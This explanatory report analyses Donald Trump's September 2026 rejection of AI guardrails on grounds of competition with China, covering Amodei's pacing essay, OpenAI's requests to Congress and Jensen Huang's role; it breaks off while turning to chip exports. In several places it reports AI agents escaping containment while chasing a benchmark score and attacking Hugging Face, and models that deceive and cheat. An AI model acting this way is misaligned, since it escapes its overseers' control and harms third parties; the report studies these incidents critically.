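# Competition with China as Donald Trump's reason for rejecting AI guardrails in September 2026

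## What guardrails was Trump asked to accept?

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast, and asked for slower development and closer government oversight. President Donald Trump refused, arguing mainly that restrictions would hand America's lead to China. The companies are *frontier labs*, which build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Frontier models write text and computer code, and can also work as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier labs include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind.

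Politicians and executives use *guardrails* loosely, for almost any rule or practice meant to keep AI development or use safe, from publishing test results to capping how quickly models may improve. Two people can both favor guardrails and agree on very little. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" that September. He offered no concrete steps. So it matters which guardrails the companies had in mind.

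No binding federal safety rules for frontier models existed at the time. According to Superville and Tang, even narrow attempts in Congress had failed over the years. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei (2026) complained that the White House, Congress and the labs had made "no serious effort to control" AI. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 on measuring what advanced models can do in hacking. California and New York had gone further by requiring frontier developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of recommendations from June 2026.

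### A resignation and an essay

Unease inside the labs had been growing since the summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, 1,134 lab employees signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pacing* here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety measures can keep up.

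The subject reached a much larger public on Tuesday, September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but admit their fear in private.

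Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain if his warning made AI seem more powerful and raised Anthropic's valuation, because he had left two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. This is good evidence that people inside the labs are sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since nobody has a tested method for calculating such a probability.

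Coxon's own requests were fairly general. In television interviews that weekend, he argued for international rules alongside industry self-regulation and hoped the United States and China could slow down together.

OpenAI sent its wish list to Congress the day after Coxon's post. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed it over the weekend, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models. Trump gave his first answer to reporters on Sunday. Microsoft's code of conduct came out on Monday, September 14, so it was not part of what he had turned down the day before.

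### What each of them asked for

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and Amodei thinks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast goes far beyond the attack itself, which he says hurt no one and cost little.

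Amodei proposes that labs keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he writes. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which makes them worth studying. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

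The plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a suitable evaluator, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other labs. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Stanciuc.

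The second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." The labs need Washington's permission for this, because competitors who jointly agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked for a waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, answered that the leaders of the labs could slow down on their own by agreeing not to build superintelligence. But antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) notes that AI executives had already said a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent. Sacks is right that any single lab may slow down whenever it likes, but it would then lose ground to rivals that did not.

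In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that benefit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei concedes that verifying compliance would be hard.

In effect, the essay's requests to the president were a legal duty to admit evaluators, an exemption from antitrust law, and diplomacy. The limit on the rate of progress is the vaguest part. Herrera writes that it was unclear that week whether a pact among the labs would stop certain work or only slow it, and how anyone would monitor the parties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and had a stock market listing on the way. His objection is strongest against the second step, in which the labs would set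 the limits together, and weaker against a legal duty to admit outsiders. Amodei followed up in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes proposed principles for legislation.

OpenAI's request was the more detailed of the two, and it went to Congress. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, published it on September 9 and urged lawmakers to act before they adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what the company wanted the law to impose on itself and its competitors:

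- common protocols for testing and for independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what the developer intended
- prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls
- mandatory evaluations of a model's alignment, as a gate it must pass before deployment

OpenAI wanted these national requirements to be "capability-based," so that duties depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's June recommendations used size thresholds instead. According to BestHub, a website for software developers, they covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Size is easier to check than capability, which someone first has to measure, but a capability threshold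 follows the danger more closely.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described OpenAI's request as a reversal, coming a week after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and the protection of children who use chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline in practice and Congress later writes it into law.

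Altman's personal request was narrower. In the post seconding Amodei, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote: "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination." His company's appeal to Congress three days earlier shows that he wanted domestic law as well. On international coordination, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the United States in the lead.

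Superville and Tang report that Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, and Roytburg reports that he argued for stronger safety measures. Neither account includes a specific proposal from him.

Microsoft drafted rules for its own models and asked nothing of Trump. Under Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that people can understand. A model that breaks the code to finish a task is considered to have failed the task. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the company had worked on the document for five or six months and planned to train future models on it after six weeks of public feedback. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted other labs to coordinate, by which he meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible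 third parties." He was less receptive to talk of extinction and called Hubinger's 10% figure "not really a helpful frame." He also saw practical obstacles to embedded evaluators, starting with who would count as neutral.

### From disclosure to limits on pace

The proposals differ most in how much power they give outsiders to stop a lab from doing what it wants. The lightest is *disclosure*, in which the lab does as it likes and tells others about it. Suleyman's request is of this kind, as are the incident reports and written notices on OpenAI's list and much of what California and New York already required.

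*Testing before release* is a stricter requirement than disclosure, but how much stricter depends on what happens after a bad result. If the lab only has to publish the result, the rule is little more than disclosure. OpenAI asked for the stricter version, in which a model has to pass the test before it can be released. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is harder to rank, because they could not block a release but would see far more than an examiner who tests only the finished model.

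Under *licensing*, a lab needs a regulator's permission before it may train or release a model. Neither Amodei's three steps nor OpenAI's list includes a license by name. A mandatory gate comes close to one if a government agency decides who passes, but Stanciuc does not report who OpenAI thought should decide. Anthropic had moved closer to licensing in June, when it recommended mandatory outside testing and, according to BestHub, legal authority for governments to block dangerous deployments. Under those recommendations, a lab would still not need permission to release a model, though the government could block it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the recommendations, Amodei doubted that political institutions could move fast enough to keep up with AI.

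*Liability* makes a company pay for the harm its models cause. It is also missing from the essay and the OpenAI list. Its place in the order is debatable because its weight depends on the size of the damages. Modest damages would burden a frontier lab less than a mandatory test, but unlimited damages could keep a model off the market.

*Limits on pace* are the most restrictive guardrail. They apply to research and training, before there is any product to examine, and could hold back a lab even if its models had passed every test. Amodei asks for them in his second step, with support from Altman and Musk. An argument about losing a race to China applies most clearly to these limits, and it is harder to see how a duty to report incidents would make anyone lose.

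Local restrictions on building data centers, the warehouses of computers on which labs train and run their models, do not make any model safer. People who oppose data centers worry about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that Roytburg cites, 61% of Americans, and 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their own community. A law on testing models would not stop that construction. Lehane asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September, but he warned in a later memo that a vote for a data center moratorium could age as badly as the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump treated the two issues as one, describing a single conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers."

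## What did Trump say, and how does his argument run?

Trump was defending data centers in similar terms weeks before Amodei's essay. *President Trump Has a Blunt Message for Those Opposing AI Data Centers* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in early August he warned that rejecting them would put economic growth and American leadership in AI at risk. When Amodei and Altman raised a different subject in September, he largely reused this argument.

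### From the "Golden Goose" to the "Hoax Buster"

On Monday, August 31, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that communities could have only one reason for not wanting data centers: "they want to end up being backwards and poor." TechRadar's *'Let data reign'* quotes the sentence in full and notes that he did not address concerns about energy and resources. Herrington (2026), in *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*, quotes the line that became a slogan: "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." (In the fable, a man kills his goose that lays golden eggs to get the gold inside, and finds none.) Trump's case already included China, which he thought could not be happier about the backlash, according to Christoph (2026), in *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics*. But at that point, eight days before Coxon's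 resignation, the dispute was over matters like electricity bills, which 77% of Americans feared AI would raise, according to a June poll that Herrington cites.

On Sunday, September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Superville and Tang report that Trump replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He acknowledged a need for some regulation but named no rule. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before blaming unidentified "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen." He also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

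By Monday morning, Trump's aides had pressed him to change course and announce AI regulations in a prime-time address, according to Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026). He did the opposite, in six posts according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

The morning post began with his alternative to legislation, that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He took credit for stopping Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and claimed that the government already had "tremendous" legal power over the companies. He then alleged a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and wrote that "the only one that is happy" about it was China. He finished with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a promise that America would stay ahead, and a warning: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" The passages in Reuters' *Trump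 says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) match this wording. Dunya News' *Trump rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026) wrongly dates the warning about traitors to Sunday, when it in fact closes Monday's post.

A later post focused more on business. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," as quoted by Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. In the same post, he dismissed "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" as a "HOAX". According to Dunya News, Trump that Monday attributed the whole debate to the United States "leading, by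 a lot, every other country," and again warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose." He also predicted that the technology would be bigger than the internet, a forecast that Hindustan Times used for its headline, *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026).

Trump posted three more times in under twenty minutes that afternoon, in the order given by Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In the first post, he called the critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests in mind. In the second, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities." In the third, he grouped the fear of an AI takeover with global warming, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and blamed "Radical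 Left Dumocrats." The label fits poorly, because the critics included Elon Musk, who had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024.

Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Monday, and the two agreed that the alarm was excessive. Three days after the midterm elections of November 3, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) described him as still praising the "riches" that AI brings.

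### The argument before September 2026

Trump has linked AI rules to losing to China since the start of his second term. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed his own order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy and required agencies to look for actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed that goal.

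In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a shorter version of the same idea. Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025), they dealt with "woke" AI, faster data center construction, and exports. But the White House also took some of AI's dangers seriously enough to recommend, in the same plan, research on how to understand and control AI systems and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

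That November, Trump used the argument against state regulation of AI. He wrote that investment in AI was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, that overregulation by the states threatened this growth, and that China could "easily catch" the United States unless lawmakers agreed on "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." In December he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation for a single national framework.

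Trump had already said almost everything he said in September 2026 in 2025, with one important difference. In 2025 he objected to having fifty rulebooks, which is a reasonable complaint for a company that has to satisfy fifty regulators, and which implies that one federal rulebook would be an improvement. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for national rules, although it was also backing bills in California. Trump could have claimed this as a victory for his position, but he answered that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed.

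### The premises

Put in order, the statements of August and September give an argument with five premises:

1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. Whoever wins the race gains a decisive advantage.
3. Restrictions would slow the United States but not China.
4. AI and data centers drive American economic growth.
5. The dangers are a hoax, or else winning and a strong president will take care of them.

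Trump's argument depends on the premise that restrictions would slow only one side. If they slowed both countries equally, the lead would stay the same and China would have no reason to be pleased. Trump never quite stated this premise, but he came closest when he claimed that Xi Jinping, China's president, had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

Trump drew several conclusions from this material, and they do not all depend on the same parts of it.

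| Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The United States should not limit the pace of AI | A decisive prize, restrictions that slow only the United States, and dangers smaller than the cost of losing |
| Congress should pass no new rules on models | The same claims, for every kind of rule, or else a president and existing laws that can handle whatever goes wrong |
| Communities should accept data centers | Growth that reaches those communities; the race adds a national reason |
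| Opponents are serving China | Evidence of foreign direction, which none of the premises supplies |

The American lead matters less to Trump's argument than his emphasis on it suggests, because the case for speed would be at least as strong if the United States were behind. The size of the lead does matter. A country that is years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead, so Trump weakened his argument against pacing when he said that America was leading "by a lot." The argument is strongest if the lead is only a few weeks, because six months of safety work would then erase it.

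The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" has a similar difficulty. In an ordinary industry, nobody wins permanently, and the firm or country in second place can still do very well. The claim is literally true only if AI becomes so powerful that the country in second place never recovers. People who worry about losing control of AI expect roughly the same thing, and they fear that such a system might not do what its makers want. Trump can consistently believe in the power and reject the danger only if he also believes that very powerful AI will be easy to control. He gave no reason to think so. On Sunday he said that the bad outcomes "won't happen," and on Monday he compared them to other alarms that he considers false.

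### "Some regulation" and "hoax"

Trump contradicted himself most clearly by acknowledging on Sunday that some regulation was needed, then posting on Monday that a strong president is the only control AI needs. Calling an AI takeover a "hoax" is less of a problem by itself, since someone can think a takeover is a fantasy and still want rules against AI-assisted fraud. But Trump also applied the word to "all other things bad," even though OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July.

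The argument that winning will take care of the risks holds for some dangers but not others. Having better AI than China would help if China used advanced AI to attack American networks, but it would help much less if a developer failed to control its own model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American lab, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them.

A strong president could in principle stop a lab, and Trump cited his treatment of Anthropic as proof. ABC News reports that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Such a substantial restriction on an American frontier lab counts against the premise that restrictions help China win the AI race, unless Trump thinks that only restrictions in statutes do damage. His real objection seems to be to rules he would not control.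 A president can act faster than Congress, but he has to know what is happening inside the labs, and he eventually leaves office. The reporting duties and resident evaluators that Amodei and OpenAI asked for would have given this president, and the next one, much of that information.

### Two quarrels and one conspiracy

The people who want rules for AI models and the people who don't want a data center nearby overlap only partly. A farmer worried about the local water supply may have no opinion about alignment, and the labs that asked for rules on models need more data centers. "Don't kill the Golden Goose" is a reply to people who oppose data centers, and it answers Amodei only if outside evaluators or a slower training schedule would end the investment. Trump asserted that they would when he wrote of "oblivion and bankruptcy", but he did not argue for it.

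Trump claims that a foreign plot connects the two groups, but the evidence for it is thin. Hampton (2026), in *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*, traces the idea to at least June, when Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" behind the opposition to data centers. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, had made a similar claim about opponents of a data center he planned in Utah. He later conceded that he had "no evidence," and two of the groups he named sued him for defamation. In a Gallup survey that Hampton cites, 71% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed a data center in their area. Opposition on that scale hardly needs a foreign explanation, though China may well welcome the dispute and its agents may even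 be feeding it.

On September 16, two days after Trump's warning to "traitors," the Justice Department issued an unusual public reminder that anyone who acts for a foreign power in public activities, including demonstrations, must register with the government or risk up to five years in prison. The notice did not mention AI or data centers, and it affirmed the right to free speech. The journalist Ken Klippenstein connected the notice to Trump's posts, an inference that rests on its timing and the president's language.

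A supporter could make Trump's argument coherent by saying that "hoax" refers only to extinction and robot armies, which leaves room for rules against ordinary misuse. The supporter would say that existing law covers most of that misuse, and that where it falls short, the president can act against a particular company within days, while a statute might be out of date before it took effect. A town that blocks a data center deprives the labs of computing power, which slows the country much as a cap on training would, so it makes sense to fight both at once. The leading country also gets to write the international standards and can bargain with Beijing from a position of strength.

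This version of the argument is coherent, and its point about data centers is a good one. But it is a somewhat generous reading, because it leaves out the talk of treason, the "all other things bad" and the claim that a president is the only control AI needs. It also depends on Trump being right that nobody will lose control of an AI system in a way that matters. If there is even a few percent chance of such a loss of control, a supporter would have to show that losing the race is worse, and Trump can skip that comparison by using the word "hoax".

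### Vance's Trojan horse

Vice President JD Vance gave a separate reason for distrusting the labs, one that does not depend on the dangers being a hoax. He acknowledged the risks and said that the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly" while keeping the advantage over China. But he was bothered by frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them," which felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse," as Dunya News quotes him. Roytburg takes him to mean *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

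This has happened in other industries. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, and its smaller competitors complained that the law would protect its dominance. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that AI regulation could only benefit the large labs, because they can afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff. If a requirement costs every company about the same amount, OpenAI can easily pay it, but it may put a company with thirty employees out of business.

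The labs reply that they want the rules to apply to themselves and not to small companies. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy. Amodei answered that the California safety law his company supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic's June 2026 recommendations had similar thresholds. Altman addressed the downside of pacing more directly in a September post quoted by ABC News. "Pacing will be well worth this cost," he wrote, and added that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies "should justify recklessness."

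The exemptions answer Luria's point fairly well for startups. They are less reassuring to a company just above the threshold that is trying to catch up with Anthropic, or to one that expects to cross it soon. If the labs' motives are entirely selfish, that is a reason to read their drafts closely and let other people write the final text, but it doesn't show that frontier models are safe without testing.

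Vance's suspicion is also hard to reconcile with Trump's question about the history of business. Trump thought the rules would bankrupt the labs, while Vance thought the labs wanted them for their own advantage. Neither man said which rule he meant, and they are unlikely both to be right about the same one. A duty to test models and report incidents would cost a rich lab little and might keep rivals out, so it fits Vance's worry better. A strict limit on pace could cost the labs a great deal of revenue, which is closer to what Trump had in mind.

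### Johnson's milder version

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the China argument without the claim of a hoax. According to Superville and Tang, he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away," and did not want the country to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China," which he called a national security threat. He asked people not to panic but called the issue a top priority for Congress.

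Johnson thinks the race limits how heavy the guardrails can be, whereas Trump, at least on Monday, treated it as a reason to have none beyond himself. Johnson's position is easier to defend, because he only has to claim that some rules would reduce the lead by more than their benefits justify. But he also has to go through the proposals one at a time and identify those rules, which he had not begun to do. He proposed "one big meeting" with the industry's leaders and wanted it to happen quickly. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, expected administration officials to meet that week to discuss the next steps, and thought the president would want to hear from members of Congress too.

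## What part did Nvidia's chief executive play?

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and built it into the dominant maker of the chips that frontier labs use to train and run their models. In September 2026, he argued against new laws while several of his largest customers asked for a slowdown. Trump phoned him in front of an audience that month. Huang has also spent much of Trump's second term asking for permission to sell chips to China, which makes him an awkward ally for Trump, who rejects guardrails on the grounds that they would help China catch up.

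### The call

On the morning of Monday, September 14, Huang was giving an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump phoned him. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, the summit belongs to the All-In podcast, whose four hosts are investors, including David Sacks. Huang put Trump on speakerphone, and Trump joked that a man who can design the most complex chip in the world "can't figure out how to put you on speaker."

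*Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "The robots will not be taking over," and soon afterwards, "The whole thing is a hoax." Trump was more tentative about China than in his posts that day. He thought the opposition to AI was playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, and added, "That could be political people. It could also be China." Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," and also promised him that every industry, company and state would win in "the AI race of America."

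Trump then said data centers "make people wealthy, and they make states wealthy" (Kobie, 2026, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*). He called them the oil of the next 20 or 25 years and complained about states that refuse permits.

Most of this is on video, in clips from the room that circulated on social media within hours and in footage the podcast posted on its own account. Two stronger claims come from a reporter's paraphrase. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Trump criticized the push for a slowdown as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, but it quotes him saying only that it "could" be China. It also reports, without a direct quotation, that Huang told Trump that he had seen through the complexities of the issue. The footage does not make clear why Trump called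 at that moment or whether anyone at the summit expected him to.

### Huang's own position

Huang spoke separately about the safety fears at the same event and was more careful than Trump. He said Coxon had shown "great courage" and that organizations should take whistleblowers seriously. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science" and thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Scribner reports that he also thought labs should slow down or stop "if they feel that their company is out of control."

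He became blunter over the following days. At Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, he appeared on stage shortly after Amodei and urged the industry to run as fast as it could. He also said that no new laws were needed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He thought that market forces could manage the risks, according to Ingham (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. At a meeting on AI held by King Charles, he said that lawmakers should regulate products rather than treat AI like social media, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Regulate the products*.

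Huang then told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. This is compatible with his remark about pacing, which Scribner reports from September 14, only days before the CBS interview, although *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) presents a change of mind over several weeks. Someone certain that no catastrophe is coming can still tell a company to stop work if it has lost control of its systems. Later in September, Huang said that labs in that position should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems*.

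Together, these positions form a familiar view of how to govern a technology, in which the government enforces existing laws on products that people buy and use, customers avoid products that do not work safely, and the company that builds a model is responsible for securing it. A supporter could add that speed often helps with safety, since a lab with more and better chips can also run more tests. This approach may be enough for many ordinary defects, such as a customer service chatbot that invents refund policies.

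A law on finished products would have come too late to prevent the incident that alarmed Amodei, because the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July were still being tested. They had escaped from a containment environment and were trying to improve a benchmark score, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). Huang said of such cases, "There were incidents, and those incidents, thankfully, did no harm." Amodei agrees about that attack, but he worries about a more capable swarm, which Huang's remark does not address.

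The "false choice" argument has a similar gap. Amodei claims only that alignment research needs more time than the current pace allows, not that speed and safety always conflict. To answer him, Huang would have to show that this research can keep up with improvements in the models.

Huang's position still differs from Trump's. Trump described the danger as an invention that served his political enemies or China. Huang treated Coxon as sincere and brave but wrong about the science, acknowledged that incidents had happened, and expected a lab to stop if it lost control. He has also questioned motives, though more gently. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said at a Goldman Sachs conference the week before the summit, suggesting that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business.

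Both men concluded that Congress should not act. Huang's own principle is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because it relies on the labs to notice and admit that they are out of control. A lab might fail to notice, or might notice and say nothing while it raises money. The resident evaluators that Amodei proposed would be one way to find out whether a lab is out of control, so a person who accepts Huang's condition has a fairly good reason to want them.

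### How much does Trump listen to him?

Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, were not always close. In July 2025, Trump said he had once considered breaking up Nvidia, before he learned more about the company and Huang (Nolan, 2025, *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia*). That same month, at an AI event co-hosted by the All-In podcast, Huang called Trump America's unique advantage (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Trump 'America's unique advantage'*).

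By October 2025 Trump was phoning Huang regularly, always at 10:30 at night Washington time. Huang said they mostly talked about making America "rich" and domestic manufacturing, according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025). In June 2026 he was still describing calls "in the middle of the night" (Boak, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, 2026). The News International, drawing on Bloomberg Businessweek, counts six public appearances together in Trump's second term, including trips to Saudi Arabia, Britain and China. It quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank: "Trump loves winners, and Jensen is really good at speaking his language."

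This is strong evidence that Huang had access to Trump, but weaker evidence that he influenced him. Trump was already treating AI rules as an obstacle in the first week of his term. If he had taken his view of AI risk from Huang, he would probably have picked up some of Huang's qualifications, such as respect for whistleblowers, but he threatened "leakers" instead. It seems more likely that Trump called someone who already agreed with him on safety and whose opinion carries weight with investors.

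Huang's influence is easier to see in specific decisions. In October 2025 Trump called off a planned surge of federal forces into San Francisco and said Huang was among the people who had asked him to. Several decisions on chip sales to China, described below, also favored Nvidia. But Huang does not get everything he wants, and Trump has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

### David Sacks

Sacks connects the podcast to the White House more directly than Huang does. He is a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until the spring of 2026, when he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump appointed Huang to the same council. The News International calls Sacks a former adviser, which is true of the czar's job, but he still has an official role. As czar, he and two other officials signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025. He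 has long argued for relying on existing law and voluntary agreements, and has warned against an "FDA for AI."

Sacks told the labs in September that their leaders could simply agree not to build superintelligence. This resembles Huang's advice that a company should pause if it feels out of control, because both men put the responsibility on the people who raised the alarm. It is fair to ask this of executives who say their own product might kill everyone, and critics of the labs on the other side of the debate ask it too. But Sacks offered it as an alternative to government action, when such an agreement might well need an antitrust waiver. He was better placed than almost anyone outside the government's permanent staff to recommend that Trump grant one.

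### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia's revenue rose from $17 billion in 2021 to $215 billion in its most recent fiscal year, according to The News International. Much of that money comes from the data centers that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors depend on. A limit on the pace of training could reduce what those companies spend on chips, but rules on testing and reporting would hardly affect that spending. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on the day of the call as investors worried that chip spending would drop.

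Huang's remark about creating a problem to create demand can also be applied to him, because he has a larger financial interest in rapid building than security firms have in alarm about hacking. Trump was therefore not consulting a neutral expert on how fast the industry should go when he called Huang. Huang's financial interest does not make him wrong, any more than Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing make Amodei wrong.

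China also complicates the alliance, because Trump wants the United States to stay ahead while Nvidia wants to sell to as many customers as possible, including Chinese ones. Huang reconciles these aims by defining the race by how widely American technology is used. In October 2025 he said that US policy should prioritize capturing 80% of the global AI market, and that America could "lose this race" even though it was well ahead. By that measure, selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that builds on them is a small American victory, but it looks like help for China to anyone who defines the lead by computing power or by the capability of the best models.

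### Which chips can Nvidia sell to China?

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Nvidia was selling one of these, the H20, when Trump returned to office.

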